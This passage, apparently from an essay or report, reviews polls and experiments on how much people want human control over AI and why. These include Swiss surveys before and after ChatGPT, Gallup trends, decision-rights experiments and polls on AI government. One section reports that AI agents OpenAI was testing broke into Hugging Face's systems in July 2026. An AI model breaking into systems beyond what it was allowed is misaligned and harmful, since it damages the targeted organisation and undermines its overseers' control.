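Guingrich and Graziano also used a Prolific sample, which weakens their finding that most people weren't worried about AI. A representative sample would probably have been more worried. A gap of about nine points, as with the ban, could turn a small majority into an even split but would not reverse a large one.

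Hou and colleagues also used Prolific for their experiment on human-like language. An unrepresentative sample weakens their conclusions less, because randomly assigned groups are still comparable even if everyone in the sample is unusually calm. But people who already know a lot about AI may respond less to a packet of articles than people who have never used AI. Pauketat and colleagues warn that a message that persuades people on Prolific may be less persuasive to the general public.

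The surveys by Schubert and colleagues and by Coleman and colleagues also used online volunteers. AIMS had no question about extinction, so it can't be used to check whether their percentages are too high or too low. But the differences on AI suggest that the error could be larger than the stated margins, and that adjusting for age or education might not remove it.

### Swiss opinion before and after ChatGPT

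The best repeated measure of how much human control people want comes from Switzerland. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares a survey of 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 with one of 1,488 adults in July and August 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022.

A polling firm set quotas for age, gender and language region, and also weighted the answers to match the population in education and political orientation. The weighting had to correct a large overrepresentation of university graduates, who made up nearly half of the respondents in each round. The researchers collected the answers anonymously and compared the rounds as two separate samples, so this study can't show whether individuals kept their views either.

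Respondents said what role AI should have in each of seven decisions: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, making a medical diagnosis, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. The table shows the average over all seven.

| Best way to make the decision | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
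| AI decides, and a human always checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human decides without any AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The share who wanted no AI at all rose by 7.5 percentage points. About half of this increase corresponds to a fall in support for letting AI decide under human supervision. The totals don't show whether people who had favoured supervised AI turned against AI altogether. Some may instead have switched from supervision to advice, while others switched from advice to no AI.

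If human control means being able to correct or stop a system, every answer in the table except "AI decides alone" and "don't know" counts as wanting some human control. Together, these answers made up 90% of responses in 2022 and 92% in 2023, so the wish for some human control hardly changed while AI was becoming widely discussed. The answers did shift on how much of the decision to leave to AI.

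People wanted the most control over prisoner release, ending therapy, hiring and diagnosis. In these cases, about 40% of respondents in 2023 thought that only humans should be involved. Demand for control grew most for insurance premiums and loans, two decisions that people had previously been fairly willing to share with AI. Baumann and colleagues averaged the answers for each case on a scale that seems to run from 1 for AI alone to 4 for humans alone. The average rose from 2.33 to 2.58 for insurance premiums and from 2.55 to 2.81 for loans. The figures in the table imply an average rise of about 0.14 across all seven cases, and so only about 0.1 across the other five. There was less room for an increase where people already wanted a lot of control. The change was statistically significant in five of the seven cases.

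People also found AI decisions less acceptable. The share of answers calling them "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. Acceptance fell mainly among people without a university degree, while graduates' views stayed fairly stable. Among women, it fell significantly in five of the seven cases, but among men only for loans. If these groups really did respond differently to the news, preferences may be changing in some groups but not others.

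The reason for the shift in opinion is unclear. The researchers point to growing media coverage, which included many stories about chatbots making things up. But the study has no comparison group of people who had never heard of ChatGPT, and Swiss opinion might have changed over those 17 months anyway. By the second survey, only 4% of respondents had not heard of ChatGPT, and 45% had tried it.

Respondents in the two years may also have had different systems in mind. Both surveys described AI as the systems in use today and their obvious further developments, with examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars, but by 2023 many people would have thought of a chatbot that writes fluently and sometimes invents facts. Someone who wanted reliable decisions in both years could have accepted AI in 2022 and rejected it in 2023 without changing what she cared about. Harsanyi would then count her second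 answer, because she knew more when she gave it.

Respondents were also told to disregard "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", such as Skynet in the Terminator films. The results therefore cover ordinary decisions that affect one person at a time and don't show whether people also care who governs the world in 2500.

### The Gallup-Bentley series

Since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans each year whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that opinion improved at first and then worsened. Fewer people now trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and more expect it to reduce the number of jobs.

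| Answer | Group | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | All adults | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| AI does more harm than good | Ages 18–29 | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| Some or a lot of trust in businesses' use of AI | All adults | – | 31% | 27% |
| Some or a lot of trust in businesses' use of AI | Ages 18–29 | – | 30% | 20% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | All adults | 75% | 73% | 79% |
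| AI will reduce the number of jobs | Ages 18–29 | – | 62% | 75% |

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of American adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose by 17 points, while the share among all adults barely changed. Since people under 30 make up about a fifth of American adults, the share among older adults must have fallen from roughly 42% to 37%.

The share of young adults who thought AI does more harm than good fell to 27% in 2024 but had risen to 36% by 2025, when the share among all adults was still well below its 2023 level. The cooling that Gallup describes for 2026 therefore began a year earlier among young adults.

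Even the figures for young adults don't show that individuals changed their minds. About a quarter of the people who were 18 to 29 in 2026 were too young for the survey in 2023, and a similar number of the original group had turned 30. If the new members already had a low opinion of AI, the percentage would rise without anybody becoming more negative. But they are unlikely to explain the whole increase. If the other three-quarters had stayed at 30%, nearly all of the new members would have to think AI does more harm than good for the total to reach 47%.

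The questions measure what people think AI does, not how much control they want over it. Views on both could change together if people want control mainly because they expect harm. The available series provide only a rough test of this. Between 2023 and 2024, Gallup found attitudes to AI improving, while support for banning sentient AI rose from 62% to 66% in the AIMS survey. The rise could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that people want strict limits less when they feel better about AI.

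Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effects since 2025, but this also doesn't seem to come from a lower opinion of what AI can do. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who think AI is worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Opinion of its hiring recommendations stayed about the same. If people wanted human control only because they think machines make worse decisions, their demand for it should be weakening. Experiments are needed to find out whether people would want control over a machine they considered fully competent.

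### Polls after the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the attack in a technical report in August, and by late September it had paused training of its latest models. If the news affects how much people want humans to control AI, these events should have made them want it more.

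A pollster would have to ask the same question before and after to measure such an effect. Most questions in the polls from September and October 2026 differ from earlier ones, and none seems to repeat an earlier question about human control word for word. YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, and the only long-running trend CBS News mentions in its report on the survey is the fear that AI will take jobs.

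*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten respondents favoured human control after the incidents. But an off switch had already received at least as much support in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. Even a shocking event can't raise support much when it is already that high, so comparing these figures would reveal little even if the questions were identical.

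Questions that divide people more evenly would be more sensitive to changes in opinion. One such question could be the AI Policy Institute's choice between guardrails and a ban, because only 21% chose the ban in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If a new survey found 35%, the incidents would probably have made people want stricter control, even if the share who want some control had stayed the same.

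A large survey could also detect smaller changes. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 for the second round of Pulse, which tracks attitudes over time. With that many people in each round, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a change of about two percentage points. The equivalent figure for the AIMS survey is about four. The 2024 and 2025 rounds of Pulse could provide a baseline from before the incidents.

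In the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times. About three-quarters of Democrats but half of Republicans said "too fast". President Trump has cited China in arguing against slowing down, and some Republicans may be following his lead. Most people in both parties agreed that the government should keep AI under human control. Support for control may therefore be less likely to change with the next president than opinions about speed.

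CBS News found that most Americans want AI development to slow down but also think the country has to develop AI faster than China does. People can want both if they hope China will slow down too, but if it doesn't, they have to give up one. Their answers could then depend on which they thought of last. They might still want human control whichever they chose, because a country can stay ahead in AI and still require that people be able to switch it off.

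## Polls and experiments on wanting control for its own sake

Someone who wants human control for its own sake would still want it if machines were proven to make fewer mistakes than people, and might accept somewhat worse results to keep a person in charge. Most polls on AI can't detect this preference, because pollsters rarely say how well the AI performs and respondents rely on their own expectations, which are often low. Telling respondents to assume that the AI does better than a person helps only if they believe it and if choosing the person requires them to give something up.

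### Medical scans read by a better machine

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll with this kind of assumption. Interviewers telephoned 1,397 American adults at randomly dialled numbers between 19 and 23 March, so the respondents had not volunteered on a survey site. The margin of error is 3.3 percentage points.

If an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human in reading medical scans, 81% of respondents said they would prefer to rely on a combination of AI and a human, 14% solely on information from a human, and 3% solely on information from AI.

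So 95% wanted a person to look at the scan even assuming the machine is better at it. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, thinks this reflects the lack of trust in AI that the poll found throughout. If he is right, the preference is instrumental and would disappear if people came to trust the machine.

Respondents could also have fully accepted the assumption and chosen the combination because they wanted the most accurate reading. The assumption is that the AI is more accurate than a human, not that it is more accurate than the AI and a human together. Suppose the AI misses 5 tumours in 100, a radiologist misses 10, and their misses are independent. A hospital that investigates whenever either of them flags something will miss 5% of 10%, or one tumour in 200. It will also raise more false alarms, but many patients would accept that. A combination can do worse than the AI alone,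 for instance if the radiologist has the final say and often overrules the AI when it is right. The question doesn't specify how the two would work together or mention any drawback to using both.

If the 14% who wanted a human alone believed the assumption, they chose a less accurate reading from a person, as someone who wants human control for its own sake might. But some probably didn't believe it, since 27% of respondents said they can hardly ever trust information from AI. Both answers were more common in households with incomes below $50,000, where 36% expressed this distrust and 20% wanted a human alone, than in households above $200,000, where 17% and 8% did. Distrust doesn't explain everything, because men and women were equally distrustful (27% each), yet 17% of women and 10% of men wanted a human alone. Some of these people may want a doctor who can explain the result or answer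 for a mistake, which is again an instrumental reason.

Having an AI read a scan also leaves the decision with the patient, who can still refuse treatment. The poll came closer to measuring attitudes to control when it asked about a job in which an AI program would be the direct supervisor, assigning tasks and setting the schedule. Eighty per cent of respondents would be unwilling to take such a job and 15% would be willing, but the poll did not ask them to assume that the program would be a good boss.

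The scan question therefore lets us identify with confidence only the 3% who would do without a human reader once the machine is better. It can't show how many of the others want a human involved for its own sake. A better version would state that the AI alone finds 95 tumours in 100 while the AI and a doctor together find 93, and would then vary the gap. The number of extra missed tumours a respondent accepts would measure how much she values having a person involved. Economists have measured similar trade-offs in the laboratory, though for much smaller stakes.

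### Betting on oneself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let people bet on either themselves or a partner answering a quiz question correctly. People might bet on themselves simply because they were overconfident, so the researchers also asked participants how likely they thought each answer was to be correct.

In a working paper of the same title, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) describe the procedure in detail. The participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, looked at each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they or their partner would get it right. They could earn more by reporting their true estimates, and did not yet know that they would be betting. They then made ten choices between a bet on one of their own questions and a bet on one of their partner's. Either bet paid $20 if the answer was correct. While choosing,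 they saw their earlier estimates but not the questions, so they had no new information about the odds.

Suppose a participant thinks she has a 50% chance of answering her question correctly and her partner has a 55% chance of answering his. A bet on herself is then worth an expected 0.50 × $20 = $10, and a bet on her partner is worth 0.55 × $20 = $11. If she bets on herself, she gives up an expected $1 to have the result depend on her own answer.

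The average participant was willing to give up between $0.62 and $1.19 to rely on themselves, depending on how the researchers estimated the point at which each person would switch. That is 8% to 15% of what a bet earned on average. But under the more cautious method, 45 of the 69 people whose choices fitted a consistent price would pay nothing, 18 would pay an average of about $3, and 6 would pay to avoid relying on themselves.

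The published article reports a larger effect than the working paper. In the article, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of their choices, given their beliefs, but participants did so in 64.9%. In the working paper, the figures are 56.3% and 59.9%. The working paper also gives 64.9%, but for a separate group who saw the questions while betting and never estimated any chances. If the published comparison relies on that group, part of the 8.5-point gap could come from differences in belief that nobody recorded. The researchers suspect instead that seeing the estimates on the screen made people reluctant to give up money so openly.

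People may also have avoided betting on partners because they knew little about them, but the evidence for this is mixed. The average price was highest among participants who knew the most about their partner, but that group's excess of bets on themselves was close to zero, apparently because a few people repeatedly bet on their partner at a loss.

Betting on oneself is a somewhat odd measure of control. The participant decides which bet to take either way, and she pays to have the outcome depend on her own performance. Many people would get more enjoyment from $20 if they had won it by solving the puzzle themselves.

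### Keeping the decision

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured how much people value making a decision, apart from what they expect to get out of it. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment at the University of Cologne with the original instructions, and their paper, also titled *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, explains how it works.

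In the first part, one participant, the principal, starts out with the right to make a decision that affects her own earnings and those of another participant, the agent. Whoever ends up making the decision chooses between two projects and picks an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the project's percentage chance of success. Higher effort costs more, and only the decision-maker pays for it. In eight of the ten games, the principal earns more from one project and the agent from the other.

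The principal also sets a minimum effort for the agent. If the agent chooses at least that much effort, he gets to make the decision. Otherwise, she keeps it. Her best minimum is the effort at which she would be equally well off handing over the decision or keeping it. If she sets a higher minimum, she will sometimes keep the decision when handing it over would have earned her more.

In the second part, the same person values two lotteries, with nothing to decide or delegate. One has the payoffs and chances she would have faced if she had kept the decision, and the other has those she would have faced if an agent who just met her minimum had made it. For each lottery, she states the smallest certain sum she would accept in place of it. These sums are *K* for the lottery that stands for keeping the decision and *D* for the one that stands for delegating it. If she cares only about outcomes,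 *K* and *D* should be equal, because she chose the minimum that made the two situations equally good. If *D* is higher, she must have wanted extra compensation for giving up the decision. The value she places on deciding is (*D* − *K*)/*K*.

For example, if each point in one of the games is worth a dollar, the principal earns $180 when her preferred project succeeds, $140 when the agent's preferred project succeeds, and $100 when the project fails. An effort of 40 costs $16.

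- If she keeps the decision and chooses an effort of 40, she has a 40% chance of $164 and a 60% chance of $84, which is $116 on average.
- If an agent with an effort of 40 decides, he picks the project he prefers and pays for the effort himself. She has a 40% chance of $140 and a 60% chance of $100, which is also $116 on average.
- If an agent with an effort of 90 decides, she has a 90% chance of $140 and a 10% chance of $100, which is $136 on average.

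A principal who cares only about her average earnings should set the minimum at 40. Suppose another principal sets it at 90, and in the second part she values the lottery from keeping the decision at $116 and the lottery from handing it over at $136. She will hand over the decision only if she gains at least $20, so the value she places on deciding is 20/116, or about 17%.

This is close to the average result. Bartling and colleagues found a value of 16.7%, and Buffat and colleagues found 17.0% among 60 people deciding individually. Doubling the stakes made no difference, although participants in Cologne still earned only about €25 each.

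The second part is necessary because few people care only about averages. A cautious principal might dislike the wide gap between $84 and $164 and hand over the decision for less. Since she prices both lotteries herself, her caution affects those prices too. The lotteries also pay another participant, so her prices reflect any wish to be generous. Neither study found that the value of deciding was related to loss aversion or to the illusion of control, the mistaken belief that one can influence chance events.

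The 17% is still what remains after the researchers accounted for other explanations, so it includes any other reason people set the minimum too high. Some may have asked for more than they needed out of habit, as people do when they bargain. Others may have disliked leaving a decision to somebody who would use it for his own benefit, and that dislike might not extend to an AI system that shared their aims. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because individuals in Cologne placed a clearly positive value on deciding in all ten games, including the two in which both projects paid the same. But even in those two games, the agent would have wanted to put in less effort.

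None of these experiments used AI. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a study closer to the subject, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), who found that people are unwilling to use algorithms that predict far better than they do unless they can slightly affect the result. This is similar to the finding that 81% wanted both AI and a human to read a scan. If a small effect is enough, people may not want much control. However, someone who thinks the algorithm occasionally makes an absurd prediction also has an instrumental reason to want to adjust it.

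Together, the experiments make it likely that some people want control over their own affairs partly for its own sake, but that most would not pay much for it. An individualist can easily count this preference because it is about a person's own life.

### From one person's life to humanity's course

People can lose control over their own lives while humanity keeps control of its future, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a human parliament could require AI to read every medical scan, set every work schedule and decide every loan application. Conversely, AI systems could decide on all laws and wars while leaving people free to choose their own jobs, homes and doctors.

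In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They say control always depends on who has it, whether a person, a group or humanity, and at what level. They also argue that humanity might stay in control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Most polls describe human control over AI differently. A respondent who wants people to be able to stop AI may value that ability for its own sake, or may care only about people being able to get what they want.

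Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives* reports that most Americans feel they have little or no say in whether AI plays a part in their lives. The Verge Today's *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives* puts the figure at 57% and reports that 61% wanted more control over how AI is used. Someone might give these answers because she is tired of chatbots on her bank's helpline, and have no opinion about who should govern the world in 2500. Pew also didn't tell respondents to assume that AI would serve them well.

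Some people may want to feel in control more than they want to be in control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) begins with Formula 1 drivers who complain that AI now helps determine how their engines deploy power at critical moments. A driver might be content in a car that corrected her mistakes without her noticing. On a hedonistic theory, she would have lost nothing, but if she values driving the car herself for its own sake, the hidden corrections frustrate that preference.

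The laboratory results don't carry over to humanity either, because a participant who keeps a decision makes it alone, while a voter in a large country has almost no say in its future and even less in humanity's. If AI systems replaced human governments, she would lose her vote, and the rest of the control would pass from strangers to machines. If she valued only her own say, she should be willing to pay almost nothing to prevent this.

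So if she does care a great deal, she must want something the experiments didn't measure. She wants people to decide, even though she will hardly ever be one of them. That is mostly an external preference, so Dworkin's rule excludes it, and so does Parfit's Success Theory unless she has made the cause part of her own life. It could still be stronger than any preference for personal control. Many people have risked their lives for their country's independence when the most control they could personally gain was a single vote. They often had instrumental reasons too, because foreign rulers had treated them badly.

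Buffat and colleagues provide a little evidence on shared decisions, because they also studied 30 pairs of principals who had to agree on every choice. On average, the pairs valued deciding at 17.6%, almost the same as individuals, so people don't seem to value a decision less just because they share it with one other person. But the average was 8.6% for the 21 pairs in which neither member reported feeling excluded or giving up during the discussions, and 38.7% for the nine pairs in which at least one member did.

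Nine pairs is a small sample, and the researchers grouped the pairs by what they reported afterwards, so conflict may not have caused the higher value. Pairs that communicated badly may also have set their minimums more carelessly, which the method would record as valuing deciding for its own sake. Even if the result holds for two students chatting about a project, humanity's eight billion people are in a very different situation.

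Many people may also doubt that they have any say in humanity's decisions about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 5% said that the people or organisations leading AI development represent their interests, 47% said that they don't, and 46% didn't know enough to say. For the 47%, human control may mean control by people they never chose. Some pollsters have come close to asking whether they would prefer a competent machine to those people.

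### Polls on government by AI

The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports that a quarter of Europeans in one survey would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions. The survey predates the chatbots that most people now think of as AI, but a more recent American poll found even more support among younger voters.

In that poll, Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, asked likely voters aged 18 to 39 about a proposal to take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions. Forty-one per cent supported it, including 21% strongly, and 49% opposed it, including 35% strongly. The Christian Post reports that 36% supported giving AI control over the rights of individuals and families, including those related to speech, religion and property.

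The alternative to AI in both polls was politicians, whom many people dislike. Someone who thinks their representatives are corrupt might choose AI over them and still prefer honest people to AI. The Washington Times (2025) reports that some analysts it contacted took the American result to mean that more young people think AI can run public services better than human bureaucrats. If they are right, the supporters care about results. But many of the 49% may have opposed the proposal because they expect AI to govern badly, so they may also care only about results.

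Another question in the American poll asked about giving AI control for a good purpose. According to The Christian Post, 35% supported putting an advanced AI system in charge of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war, somewhat fewer than supported letting AI make policy. A good purpose may not reassure people much, but an AI that controls every large army is also a more frightening idea than one that makes policy. Respondents also weren't told that the system would succeed in reducing deaths.

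The support for AI government limits how many young voters can want human rule for its own sake, above all other considerations. If the 41% meant what they said, they would accept government by machines at least when the alternative is today's lawmakers, but they may not have meant it to be permanent. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 74% of voters under 35 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. If both figures held for the same group, at least 15% would want both an AI government and a way to switch it off. If the public could appoint and dismiss an AI government, it would be delegating its decisions while keeping control of them.

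### What a better survey would ask

As reported, none of these questions tells people to assume that AI would govern well, and none mentions whether they could remove it. A question about final preferences has to do both. It could read as follows:

"Suppose that fifty years from now AI systems make the laws and run the economy. They do this better than any human government ever has. There is no war or poverty, and people are free to live as they like. Nobody can remove the systems from power. Would you accept this, or would you rather have a human government under which people lived two years less on average?"

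The two years test whether people would give something up to keep human government. Other respondents, chosen at random, could read "just as long" or "ten years less" instead, to show how quickly support for human government falls as the loss grows. Afterwards, the pollster should ask everyone how well they think AI would really govern. If those who expect it to govern badly are much more likely to reject AI government in the question, many of them probably didn't accept the question's assumption.

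Someone could also reject this arrangement because they object to any ruler nobody can remove, human or machine. To test for this, pollsters could describe equally good outcomes to four randomly assigned groups, varying only whether a person or a machine governs and whether voters can remove that ruler. The table shows invented results.

| Who governs | Voters can remove them | Nobody can remove them |
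|---|---|---|
| A council of people | 90% accept | 40% accept |
| AI systems | 80% accept | 30% accept |

In this example, acceptance falls by 10 points when AI replaces people as rulers, and by 50 when the public loses the power to remove its rulers. Most people who reject permanent rule by AI would then be doing so because they want self-government, and they would object nearly as much to a permanent council of wise people. If the two figures were swapped, most of them would be objecting to rule by machines.

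A survey question about AI systems taking humanity's place would have to leave out violence, because otherwise the answers would mostly reflect people's wish not to be killed. Respondents could rank three versions of the year 2500. In the first, people live rich and happy lives. In the second, people gradually stopped having children and the last ones died peacefully long ago, but AI systems with feelings live lives that are just as rich and happy. In the third, people died out in the same way and left nobody behind.

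The informative question is which step is worse, as in Parfit's comparison of peace, near-extinction and extinction. Respondents who think more is lost between the first world and the second want humanity in particular to continue, while those who think more is lost between the second and the third care mainly that somebody is there to enjoy life. Respondents would also have to say whether they believe a machine could be happy, since anyone who doesn't would see little difference between the second world and the third.
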